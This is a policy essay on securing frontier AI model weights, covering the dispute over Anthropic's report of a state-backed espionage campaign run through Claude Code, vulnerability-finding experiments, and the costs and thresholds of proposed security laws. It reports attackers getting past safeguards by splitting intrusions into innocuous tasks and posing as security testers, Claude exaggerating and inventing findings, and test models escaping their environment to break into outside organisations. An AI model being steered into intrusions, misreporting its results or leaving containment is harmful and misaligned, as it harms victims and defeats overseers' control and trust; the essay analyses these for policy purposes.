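The fiercest public argument about exaggeration concerned an attack in which nobody stole model weights. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* said that a group sponsored by the Chinese state had used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, to target roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic said it had confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions".

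The hackers built a framework that split each intrusion into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Claude then mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main decisions, such as whether to start an attack and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

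That estimate is based on how the group used its accounts. Requests peaked at several per second, faster than a person could type them, and far more data went into the model than text came out. This is reasonable evidence that software was doing most of the typing, but only Anthropic could see the logs. The company named no victims and did not explain how it had identified a Chinese state group. It also did not publish any indicators of compromise, the technical traces (such as the addresses of an attacker's computers) that let other organisations check their own networks. It did disclose that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work.

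Politicians reacted quickly. Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation of AI. Senators Hassan and Ernst (2025) wrote to the National Cyber Director in response to the report. The House Homeland Security Committee (2025) asked Anthropic to testify, in a letter that repeated both the company's "first documented case" claim and its caveat about fabricated results. According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, Yann LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to stoke fear and win rules that would disadvantage open models.

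LeCun made two accusations, and the evidence for them differs. His claim that the study was weak had support from people with no obvious stake in open models. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that it contained no indicators and that the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* also quotes Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, who credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but said that outsiders still could not tell which tasks AI had accelerated. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get a model to do things that nobody else could,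 according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*.

These critics mostly questioned how much the AI had contributed and whether defenders could use the report. Tentler came closest to disbelieving the report, but none of them accused Anthropic of inventing the campaign. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, noted the missing details and the low success rate, but thought it would be foolish for defenders to assume that AI-enabled hacking would stay at this level.

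Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, acknowledged to CyberScoop that people had to build the framework, which was the hardest part, and that Claude did not move on to the next step until someone had reviewed the last one. He estimated that the work would have taken a team of about ten without Claude. He also said that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with companies and research labs. He based the Chinese connection on overlaps with earlier state operations, the choice of targets, and working hours of nine to six with weekends off. Much of this is circumstantial, as he more or less admitted, but he said there was other evidence he could not reveal.

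Anthropic's description of an attack "largely executed without human intervention" was somewhat stronger than its own staff's account. Others then added to the overstatement. CyberScoop wrote that the group had used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic had reported about 30 targets and only a few successful breaches. Lee's *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, an article for the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, described "approximately 30 US targets", but Anthropic had said the targets were in several countries.

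There is less support for LeCun's accusation about motive. Anthropic's report does not mention open-weight models or ask for legislation. It recommends that security teams try using AI for defence, that the industry share information about threats, and that AI companies invest in safeguards. The group used a closed model, so the episode does little to promote closed models. An opponent of open release could still cite it, because Anthropic was able to ban the accounts and nobody could have done that with a downloaded model. But Murphy or someone else would have had to make that argument, because the report does not.

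Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous uses, has since told the U.S. House hearing under oath that "Claude's code was not compromised, nor were Anthropic's labs infiltrated". The attackers were misusing a service, so better protection of the weights would not have stopped them. Anthropic also seems to have responded to some of the criticism. Its September 2026 threat report includes indicators of compromise, and security experts have largely applauded it, according to Martin, although it still doesn't reveal how much misuse the company detects overall. For one Russian-linked campaign, Anthropic could point to a Microsoft investigation of related activity, whereas the 2025 report offered no such outside check.

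This evidence supports a security rule only indirectly. Anthropic detected the hackers because they worked on its servers. It would not have noticed a group using a stolen copy of Claude, or one using a good open-weight model. The value of stolen weights to a thief therefore depends on how much better they are than the models anyone can download. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she would have expected state hackers to build something in-house, and suspected that this group wanted to be seen.

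### What would a thief gain?

Provos's experiments give a partial answer. Anthropic had announced that Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws that nobody had noticed for decades. Provos's open-source program, IronCurtain, has a model read the code, guess where a weakness might be, build a test, run it and check the result. It also keeps track of the work over a long period. He says this support let Opus, Sonnet and GLM 5.1 match the Mythos findings.

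Provos then used GLM 5.2 for a harder task, a complete demonstration of an escape from QEMU. QEMU simulates a computer and is meant to isolate whatever runs inside it from the real machine. The escape went through a simulated device that exists for teaching. He concludes that finding vulnerabilities depends mainly on organising the work, so if someone blocks access to one model, "the same workflow runs on another".

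He also accuses Anthropic of inconsistency. Two months after the Mythos announcement, Amazon researchers reported a way around the safeguards of another model, Fable 5, and US export controls briefly forced both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Anthropic then stressed that less capable models could reproduce the reported findings. This suggests that the company describes its models as exceptional or ordinary depending on what suits it. But the two statements are compatible, because the Amazon findings concerned minor flaws that were already known, while the Mythos announcement was about new ones.

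The experiments lower any estimate of the marginal risk of a stolen Mythos, meaning the danger it adds to what existing tools allow. He also cites Verizon's finding that companies fully repaired only 26 percent of the flaws on a US government list of those that attackers were known to exploit. Many attackers don't need new flaws when the old ones still work. Anthropic's own records are consistent with this. In its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the hackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and only one misuse case, which was distillation, involved Fable or Mythos. Either the weaker models were good enough for them or the controls on the stronger ones worked, and the published cases don't show which.

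Provos's essay does not establish that weights need little protection, because it does not compare how often each model succeeded or what each success cost. A spy agency that wants hundreds of new flaws might care a great deal about a model that finds them at half the cost. His comparison is also with Mythos Preview, so it cannot show how far ahead of the open models the next closed model will be.

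A result about hacking also does not carry over to biology. Provos asked GLM 5.1 to design a yeast that makes caffeine, a harmless stand-in for more dangerous work, and the design's target yield was more than 100,000 times what scientists had published. A better closed model might add more in biology. He also cites a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks. Of those with access to frontier models, 5.2 percent completed the core workflow, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and a state that could steal weights would probably not give them to novices.

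Provos's result is least relevant to Nevo's concern about sabotage. If a bank's or an army's model contains a hidden flaw, it hardly matters that a similar model is free to download. A legislator who accepted both arguments might require protection against tampering for all widely used models, but expensive protection against copying only for models well ahead of the open ones.

### The labs' own failures

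In July 2026 the companies showed that their own systems were less secure than they had thought. OpenAI disclosed that its models had caused a security incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its cybersecurity tests and found that three of its models had left a testing environment and broken into the systems of three outside organisations. According to CFO Dive, they got in by fairly simple means, such as weak passwords. In these incidents the models got out, but nobody broke in to steal weights.

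These incidents still bear on lab security, because containing an AI agent and preventing the theft of weights require the same kind of barrier. RAND's higher security levels depend on isolated networks and strict limits on outgoing data. The test environment that failed at Anthropic belonged to a third party, and a developer probably guards its stored weights much more carefully. But a company that cannot keep a test agent off the internet needs to explain why others should believe its weights are safe.

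The incidents also show a weakness in the rules the labs have proposed. The security duties in Anthropic's framework protect the model from outside threats, and a company could fulfil them while testing an agent in an environment with open internet access. A critic could reasonably say that the labs had asked for rules against one danger while another was developing on their own machines.

A rule against theft can be useful even if it doesn't prevent other problems, and a regulator could read the framework's duty to secure internal development processes as covering test environments. Anthropic blamed the design of its tests and thought Claude probably wouldn't have gone online if its instructions had made clear which systems were off limits. That may be true, but instructions are a weaker safeguard than a network with no route out. Blocking outgoing connections by default, as Provos recommends,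 would help stop both agents from escaping and weights from being smuggled out.

The companies' assurances are harder to accept. Anthropic said that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the behaviour. Members of Congress replied, in a letter from Rep. Casar's office, that nobody outside the company could evaluate this claim while Anthropic withheld the logs. "We can't run AI safety on the honor system," wrote Representative Lori Trahan, who called for hearings and for the passage of the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require developers to report critical safety incidents and would let the Commerce Department suspend the development or deployment of a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". That power is a release rule and goes well beyond guarding weights. A more modest remedy for the dispute over the logs is to give an independent inspector access to them.

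## What does strong security cost, and can a smaller developer pay?

The second claim, that compliance costs shut out smaller developers, should be testable with cost figures, but most of them are missing. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what a private developer would pay to reach SL3 or SL4. The best available substitutes are the factors that drive the cost, calculations from assumed figures, and the record of similar requirements in other industries.

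### What the money buys

An isolated network is expensive because ordinary work depends on the internet. Staff regularly download software, updates and data, and on an isolated network someone has to check each of these and carry it in. The buildings and hardware also take years to plan, so a company can't add them quickly if its model turns out to be dangerous.

Encrypting a file protects model weights on a disk, but a chip has to decrypt them to compute with them, and an intruder or a dishonest administrator could copy them at that point. With "confidential computing", the processor decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that the rest of the machine can't read. It can also prove to a remote party which program it is running before it receives the key. Nevo counts this among the technologies that still need publicly supported research for AI. A developer would need to buy suitable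 chips, accept some loss of speed and employ engineers who can rebuild its software.

Vetting costs grow with the number of employees. Nevo wants government agencies to design the screening for people with access to sensitive systems and thinks it may require changes in employment law, so a company can't simply buy the full version. Monitoring costs depend less on company size, because somebody has to watch the logs day and night whether the company has fifty employees or five thousand. Somebody also has to attack the systems regularly to test them. At the highest level, Nevo wants the intelligence agencies to do this testing because commercial testers cannot reproduce some of the methods states use.

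The biggest drawback of strong security may be slower research, which doesn't appear in security budgets. Researchers get less done if they need a colleague's approval to access a model's weights, or can't copy them to try an idea. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage describes people who think that nobody can protect AI systems from sophisticated state attackers, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He calls this view reasonable but disagrees with it, and considers the weights a good target for protection.

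Some of these costs are lower for a small developer, which has fewer people to vet and less code to check. Nevo notes that a leading lab's code can run to billions of lines. The contested proposal in RAND's 2024 report to limit access to the low tens of people would be a modest change for a company of fifty but a drastic one for a company of thousands. But spies target companies for their models, so a small company with an excellent model would need much the same defences as a large one and would have less revenue to pay for them.

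The only dollar figure for the upper levels seems to be from Nevo, who said in 2025 that full-scale SL5 facilities would need "tens of billions in funding". Nevo is describing government-owned sites run jointly with companies, like the US national laboratories. The figure covers whole facilities, so it probably includes chips and buildings that a developer would need anyway, and Nevo doesn't say how much of it would go to security. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* says that SL5 could take five years of research and "massive investment", but doesn't give a number.

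Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) concede part of the critics' case in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report on how to get developers to adopt better security. They write that overly strict standards may favour well-resourced companies and create barriers for smaller ones. They reviewed security regimes in American industries such as nuclear power and health care, interviewed 17 people, and compared four approaches by the burden on industry. The burden would be highest under mandatory government standards for all high-risk developers, lower under authorisation only for developers that sell to the federal government, lower still under certification run by the industry, and zero under voluntary cooperation. The options that would burden small firms least would also provide the weakest security. These ratings are judgments of high, medium or low and are not based on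 dollar amounts.

Some useful protection is probably much cheaper than the upper levels. Provos analysed 70 breaches and concluded that three controls could have prevented or seriously hindered more than 65 percent of them: hardware-backed login, letting only approved programs run, and blocking outgoing connections by default. Those breaches were not at AI labs, and state-backed spies would look for ways around such controls. Still, a legislator unsure what to require of a smaller developer could reasonably start with these three.

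### A worked example

Suppose strong security costs every developer the same amount each year. The table shows that cost as a share of revenue. All the amounts are assumptions, chosen to illustrate how the share changes with the developer's size.

| Assumed yearly cost of security | Revenue of $500 million | Revenue of $5 billion | Revenue of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
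| $100 million | 20% | 2% | 0.2% |
| $1 billion | 200% | 20% | 2% |

If the rule costs $10 million a year, even the smallest firm could pay without much trouble. A cost of $100 million would take a fifth of the smallest firm's revenue but barely affect the largest. At $1 billion, the rule would close the smallest firm and hurt the middle one. So whether the claim about cost is true depends on the security level.

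The table exaggerates the gap because some of the cost grows with the company. If security instead cost $50 million a year plus 1 percent of revenue for vetting, extra hardware and lost chip speed, the three firms would spend 11 percent, 2 percent and 1.1 percent of their revenue on it. The smallest firm's share would then be ten times the largest's, rather than a hundred times.

A $100 million security bill would be enormous next to the training costs that RAND cited in 2024, but training costs have risen fast. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the most expensive runs had grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016, and projected that the largest would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. For a company training at that scale, $100 million a year for security is a significant expense, but raising the money for training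 is the bigger obstacle.

This weakens the charge against moderate rules for frontier developers, with two caveats. First, a company that can barely afford to train a model may not be able to afford to secure it as well, and investors may be less willing to pay for security than for chips. Second, training a model of any given ability gets cheaper over time, but securing it may not. Provos points out that Anthropic proposes to replace the computing-power threshold in its framework with a test of capability as training gets cheaper. If a company could one day train a dangerous model for $20 million, $100 million of security would cost five times as much as the training and become the main barrier to entry.

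A supporter of the rule would say that a company that can't afford to guard a dangerous model shouldn't have one. That seems right for models that would be catastrophic in the wrong hands. But a supporter who says this accepts that the rule would keep some firms out, so the dispute becomes which models are dangerous enough to justify excluding them.

### Defence contractors and the price of proof

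The closest precedent is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a US Defense Department programme for checking its contractors' security. Like a security rule for AI, it is meant to stop foreign spies from stealing valuable files from private companies. Since 2017, contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information have had to follow a federal security standard, which now contains 110 requirements. For years the department mostly relied on contractors' own assurances that they complied. According to CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, a 2022 review by the department's inspector general found violations at all ten research contractors it examined.

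CMMC added a requirement that defence contractors show they comply. Contractors with the least sensitive information assess themselves every year. At Level 2, which applies the 110 requirements, many would need an outside assessor every three years. Level 3 adds more requirements and a government inspection. The Defense Department expected the whole programme to cost about $4 billion a year, according to *Department of Defense* (2024), a notice from GAO, Congress's audit office. The department also acknowledged that the programme would have a significant economic impact on a substantial number of small firms. Small businesses make up roughly three-quarters of the defence industry's companies, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026).

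The department estimates that proving compliance would cost a small contractor almost as much as a larger one. DefenseScoop reported from the proposed rule that an outside Level 2 assessment, with the yearly confirmations that follow, would cost a small contractor nearly $105,000 and a larger one about $118,000. Assuming yearly revenue of $2 million for the small contractor and $2 billion for the larger one, that is nearly 2 percent of the small contractor's revenue over three years and about 0.002 percent of the larger one's.

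Other estimates are much higher. SBA (2026), a press release from the US Small Business Administration, puts the total at up to about $593,800 for a small firm that needs an outside assessor and $388,600 for one that can assess itself. The release doesn't explain how the agency reached these figures. Much of the difference comes from what each estimate includes. The department left out the cost of new systems, staff and repairs, on the grounds that contractors should have met the standard since 2017. CSIS considers this exclusion reasonable but says repairs can cost more than the assessment and some critics confuse the two. In November 2026 the head of a company with five employees told a House subcommittee that the company had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, assessment and repairs, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*.

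In July 2026, four months before most outside assessments were due to start, the department suspended them, mainly because of the effect on small businesses. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* describes the September instruction to contracting officers to remove the assessment requirement from solicitations and contracts. The underlying duties and the self-assessments remain. After a review of more than 1,100 responses, the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said that "Compliance doesn't equal security" and that the requirements are a heavier burden for small and medium-sized companies.

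It is less clear that the programme drove suppliers away. The SBA says that the pressure caused many firms to leave defence work or consider leaving, but it gives no count and doesn't separate the two groups. Because the outside assessments never became a general requirement, nobody can measure how many firms they would have pushed out. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a survey from that summer in which 78.2 percent of contractors were still working towards certification or already had it, while 21.9 percent had delayed or slowed down. Redspin, which ran the survey, employs certified assessors, so it has an interest in that result. The survey also covered only firms still doing defence work, so it excluded those that had left.

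The programme also had a shortage of assessors. By late 2025 it had 92 approved assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors. The Department of Defense's final rule, *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), predicted 135 outside assessments in the first year and 4,452 in the fourth. GAO warned in 2026 that the department had no documented plan for a shortage, and that frequent waivers could defeat the programme's purpose. The SBA's comparison of more than 120,000 small firms with about 100 assessors overstates the queue, since many of those firms could probably have assessed themselves.

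CMMC covers a far wider range of companies than any AI security proposal. The Defense Department buys from about 200,000 companies, including machine shops with a handful of employees. Anthropic's framework would apply only to developers that pass a computing threshold and have at least $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending. No company of that size would struggle to pay for a $105,000 assessment. But CMMC's 110 requirements are ordinary precautions compared with SL4 or SL5, so its cost is a poor guide to the cost of resisting a determined state.

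A security duty could spread in AI as it has in defense contracting, from large companies to their small suppliers. CSIS found that large contractors had been demanding Level 2 from small subcontractors whose work didn't currently require sensitive information, in case it did later. After the pause, 23.3 percent of the large contractors in Redspin's survey were easing their demands and 39.5 percent were still deciding. An AI security rule may exempt every small developer and still reach small companies that sell software or testing to the large ones. Anthropic's framework would also bind outside evaluators, some of which are small nonprofits. If only the richest evaluators could meet the security standard, AI companies would have fewer independent critics.

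Vague definitions added to the burden. Allison Giddens, co-owner of a small manufacturer in Georgia, told the House subcommittee that excessive marking of information as sensitive made it hard to work with specialist suppliers. An AI rule that covered "model weights" without specifying which models could cause the same problem, because a lab's older and weaker models don't need the same protection as its best one.

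### What happened after the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, took effect in May 2018 and applied to companies of almost every size. Unlike CMMC's outside assessments, it came fully into force, so economists have been able to study its results.

Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. They inferred this largely from timing, so other changes in the store in those years could explain part of the fall. Even so, a drop that large is strong evidence that a cost that looks small to a big company can discourage many small ones.

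*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked which outside companies more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. In the week after GDPR enforcement began, sites used 15 percent fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent, mostly because Google and Facebook gained relative share. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it persisted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely.

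The app study is a poor guide to frontier AI. An app can cost almost nothing to build, so even a modest legal cost can exceed what its maker hopes to earn, whereas a frontier developer has already spent a fortune on its models. The study would be more relevant to a rule that covered everyone with their own model, including university groups and startups that adapt existing models, and that is a good argument for exempting those groups and startups.

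The study of websites matters more because customers' choices caused the concentration. Sites dropped small suppliers, perhaps because a familiar name seemed legally safer. A bank choosing an AI supplier under a strict security law might likewise prefer the company with the best-known certificate, even when a smaller one also complied. A developer could therefore lose business because of a security rule even if it met the requirements. An exemption might make this worse, because customers could take it as a sign of weak security. A public list of approved developers, or a simple certificate that a small company could apply for voluntarily, might reduce the effect.

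### Could deadlines, grants or self-interest close the gap?

The US Defense Department has already tried phased deadlines. *DOD considers costs for small businesses to comply with CMMC AQ requirements* (Friedman, 2025) quotes its explanation that a three-year rollout would minimise the financial effect on the industry, especially on small firms. The department suspended the outside assessments and the later phases anyway. A delay helps a company that is still hiring engineers or waiting for a building, but it does little for one that can't afford the yearly cost, which is the same when the deadline comes.

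An AI rule could instead tie security requirements to what a model can do, so that a newcomer pays for strong protection only once its model needs it. This is fairer than a fixed timetable, but the newcomer would then have to pay just as it becomes a serious rival, which is the moment Provos worries about. The leaders' advantage may be smaller than it looks, though. The speaker in *Security* guessed that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps some of the most advanced starting on SL4. If that guess still holds, requiring SL4 would cost the leaders a great deal too, while requiring SL3 would mostly mean finishing work they have already started.

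Public funding deals with the cost more directly. SmallGovCon's *GAO Evaluation of CMMC Program and Important Information for Defense Contractors* explains that the government offers defence contractors free cybersecurity training and tools through Project Spectrum. Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon have grant programmes that can help pay for compliance, and CSIS suggests ten-year federal loans that the government might forgive if the contractor performs well. The existing support didn't prevent the backlash. Free training doesn't pay for a new network, and CSIS still wants more support for the upfront cost.

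For AI, the most useful subsidy would probably be engineering that every developer can reuse. Nevo proposes that the government pay to bring tamper-resistant hardware into ordinary products, and that public agencies develop ways to find and remove weaknesses in the software AI companies depend on. The SL5 Task Force spreads some of the design work in a similar way. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI labs, data centre operators and chip suppliers. A common design saves a small company from inventing its own. But if the people writing it all run enormous data centres, it may not suit anyone else, so a small developer should help write it too.

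Security advocates can also argue that protection is in a small company's own interest. A large company might survive the theft of one model, but a startup may own little else of value. RAND warns, in its work on algorithmic insights, that leaks could erase advantages that took years and billions of dollars to build. If a company would have bought some protection anyway, the rule adds only the cost of any further protection it requires. The Defense Department reasoned similarly when it left the older requirements out of its cost estimate.

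This argument justifies less spending than it seems to. If a startup's weights are worth $300 million to it, a thief would destroy all of that value, and better security cuts the yearly chance of theft from 5 percent to 1 percent, then the protection is worth $12 million a year. For a company whose weights are worth $30 billion, it would be worth $1.2 billion a year. Considering only its own finances, the startup would be right to buy the $10 million programme in the table above and refuse the $100 million one. The remaining reason to require the more expensive programme is the harm that theft would do to other people, which is a reason for the public to help pay for it.

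### Renting security, and from whom

Smaller developers could reduce the cost of strong security most by renting secure computing. A cloud provider can build one hardened facility and spread the cost of guards, monitoring and special hardware over many customers. If protecting a facility cost $1 billion a year, ten developers sharing it equally would each pay $100 million, and a developer that used a hundredth of it might pay $10 million. Small companies already rent their chips, so buying protection along with them would be a natural extension.

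The tenant must still vet its own staff, control who can log in and protect the laptops they use. It is also responsible for choosing a suitable provider. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) describes a case against two related companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace. The Justice Department alleged, among other failings, that they had stored defence documents with an outside cloud provider without making sure that it met federal requirements. The government did not point to any breach. A small AI developer could face the same risk if the law left it to judge a provider's defences itself, so a public register of approved facilities would be worth having.

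Small defence suppliers want something similar. Two witnesses at the November hearing suggested protected workspaces online, which would spare a supplier from having to set up its own storage for sensitive files. Giddens thought this would help, although her shop floor would still need printed drawings. A small AI developer might benefit even more, since nobody needs to print a model's weights and users can work with them through a restricted interface.

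But the largest cloud providers are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Google develops its own frontier models, Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic. A startup that rented its security from one of them would be paying a competitor, or a competitor's investor, for a service it needed to operate. Much of this dependence exists already, because these companies also rent out the chips. A security rule would deepen it by excluding cheaper providers that lacked the right certificate, and by making it harder to leave, since moving to another host would mean proving compliance again. The cloud companies could use the price of secure hosting to do what Salop and Scheffman called raising rivals' costs. Unlike a fixed compliance cost, the startup's hosting bill would grow with every customer it served.

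If the hardware works as intended, confidential computing lets a provider run a startup's model without being able to read its weights. It doesn't stop the provider from raising prices, giving its own models the best chips, or ending the contract. These are matters for competition law, but a legislator could also address them in the security rule itself, for example by requiring certified hosts to offer all developers the same terms and help customers move to another host.

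A government-owned facility like those Nevo proposes would spare a small developer from depending on a rival. Nevo suggests starting with small pilot sites that can run models but not train them from scratch. These sites could also house a model in an emergency, if it turned out after training to need strong protection. This might be the most valuable help for a small developer, which could get SL5 protection for one model without building anything. But Nevo describes the full-scale sites as a joint effort with the frontier labs and doesn't say who else could use them. If only the leading companies got places, the government would be paying for the advantage that critics accuse those companies of seeking.

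## Which developers do the security rules cover?

Every law and proposal in this dispute exempts some developers from its security duties. Most use two measures to decide whom to cover. One is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, written as a power of ten, so 10^26 is ten times as many as 10^25. The other is money, either what a company earns or what it spends on AI.

### What the texts require

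| Text | Who must secure weights | What it requires | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and more than $500 million in revenue the year before | Publish and follow a framework that covers the protection of unreleased weights | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | The same two lines as in California | A published framework on the Californian model | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
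| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (voluntary, backed by the AI Act) | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10^25 operations; no revenue line | Name the attackers to defend against and take matching measures until the weights are published or deleted | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and, over 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a framework that covers the security of nonpublic weights; hire an outside auditor every year | $1 million per violation, counted again each day |
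| Anthropic's proposal | Developers with a model above 10^25 operations and either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | Run a security programme for weights and infrastructure; test it regularly | Rises with repeated violations and with worldwide revenue |

Illinois's SB 315, which will require safeguards against theft and tampering, also applies to large frontier developers and takes effect on the same day as New York's law. The thresholds in these laws are becoming a template for state legislation. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah bill that used the same 10^26 and $500 million figures but died in the state senate.

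*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the enacted text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, requires a large developer to describe its approach to weight security and follow that description. The state can fine a company that breaks its own framework, but the law sets no minimum level of security, so a company that promised RAND's SL2 and delivered it would comply.

The U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), starts from nearly the same wording but would also require a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to issue minimum requirements within 180 days for every part of the framework, including weight security. The bill doesn't make clear how strict these would be. The EU's code is more specific. Its signatories agree to measures such as encrypting stored weights and checking the backgrounds of staff who can access them, or to alternatives that serve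 the same purpose.

The rules on reporting a theft differ more. In California, unauthorised access to weights is a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury, so a company would not have to report that a foreign state had quietly copied its model if nobody was hurt. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. Anthropic's proposal allows 15 days.

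California's maximum fine of $1 million is negligible for a company with billions in revenue. Under the FRONTIER Act, a violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million. That is less than 2 percent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion a year, but about a quarter of the budget of a challenger that has $1.5 billion a year. Fines tied to revenue avoid this problem, but a company with no revenue would owe nothing, so the EU allows fines of up to €15 million whatever the company earns.

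### Where the FRONTIER Act stands

Of the laws and bills discussed here, only California's law and the EU's rules were in force in early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is still a bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July, and in September the legislation tracker LegiScan listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (*US HB9925*, 2026). It grew out of a June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with the state laws. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a full House vote in December.

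The November elections changed the bill's prospects. Democrats won the House and will take over the committee in January, according to *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. The new version would expand incident reporting, add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors, and let states keep stricter laws. Trahan published an outline on 19 November, but no bill text had followed a week later, according to *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

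The July bill lapses if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January, and its sponsors would then have to introduce a new bill. The revisions that Lau and colleagues list don't change the thresholds, so the July figures are still the best guide to what a new bill might contain.

### Three invented developers

The three invented companies below make the thresholds easier to judge. The examples assume that each company's revenue and spending have stayed the same for three years.

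| | Small laboratory | Challenger | Established company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | 5×10^24 | 2×10^26 | 10^27 |
| Yearly revenue | $10 million | None | $20 billion |
| Yearly AI spending | $60 million | $1.5 billion | $15 billion |
| Covered by Anthropic's proposal? | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Large" under the FRONTIER Act? | No | No | Yes |

The small laboratory falls below every threshold, so it would have no obligations under either text, and the EU would not presume that its model poses systemic risk.

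The challenger trains at 20 times the computing threshold in Anthropic's proposal. The proposal requires a developer to meet only one of two financial tests, and the challenger meets the one on spending, so it would have to run the full security programme before it had sold anything. The FRONTIER Act requires a developer to meet both of its financial tests, so a company without revenue isn't "large" however much it spends, and the challenger would not have to publish a framework, hire an auditor or register with the government.

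The challenger would still have some duties under the FRONTIER Act, because anyone who trains a model above 10^26 operations counts as a "frontier developer". It would have to publish a report on each new model it deployed and report any theft of weights within 72 hours, but it would not have to have a plan for protecting those weights. The Commerce Department could also order it to suspend a dangerous model. The sponsors' summary, *FRONTIER Act section by section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), puts the penalty for defying such an order at up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful defiance would be a crime.

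That exemption wouldn't last long. If the challenger launched a product that earned $10 million a month, its revenue would pass $50 million in the sixth month, and it would then have 90 days to publish its framework and hire an auditor. About nine months after its first sale, it would have the same duties as much richer companies. It would still be far below California's $500 million threshold, since it would earn $120 million a year.

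All the rules cover the established company, and the FRONTIER Act also classes it as a "very large" developer, one with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months. An ordinary large developer's auditor checks whether the company follows its own framework. A very large developer must also hire a government-licensed assessor to judge whether the framework is good enough. The bill's heaviest duties therefore fall on the companies that critics accuse of wanting the bill. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, defended this design, saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way".

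### Do the thresholds catch the serious challenger?

Provos's complaint about well-funded challengers is accurate for Anthropic's proposal, and Amodei's claim to favour smaller competitors is true only for the smallest ones. The bill in Congress would burden well-funded challengers less than Anthropic's proposal would, because its computing threshold is ten times higher and it applies only once a developer has revenue.

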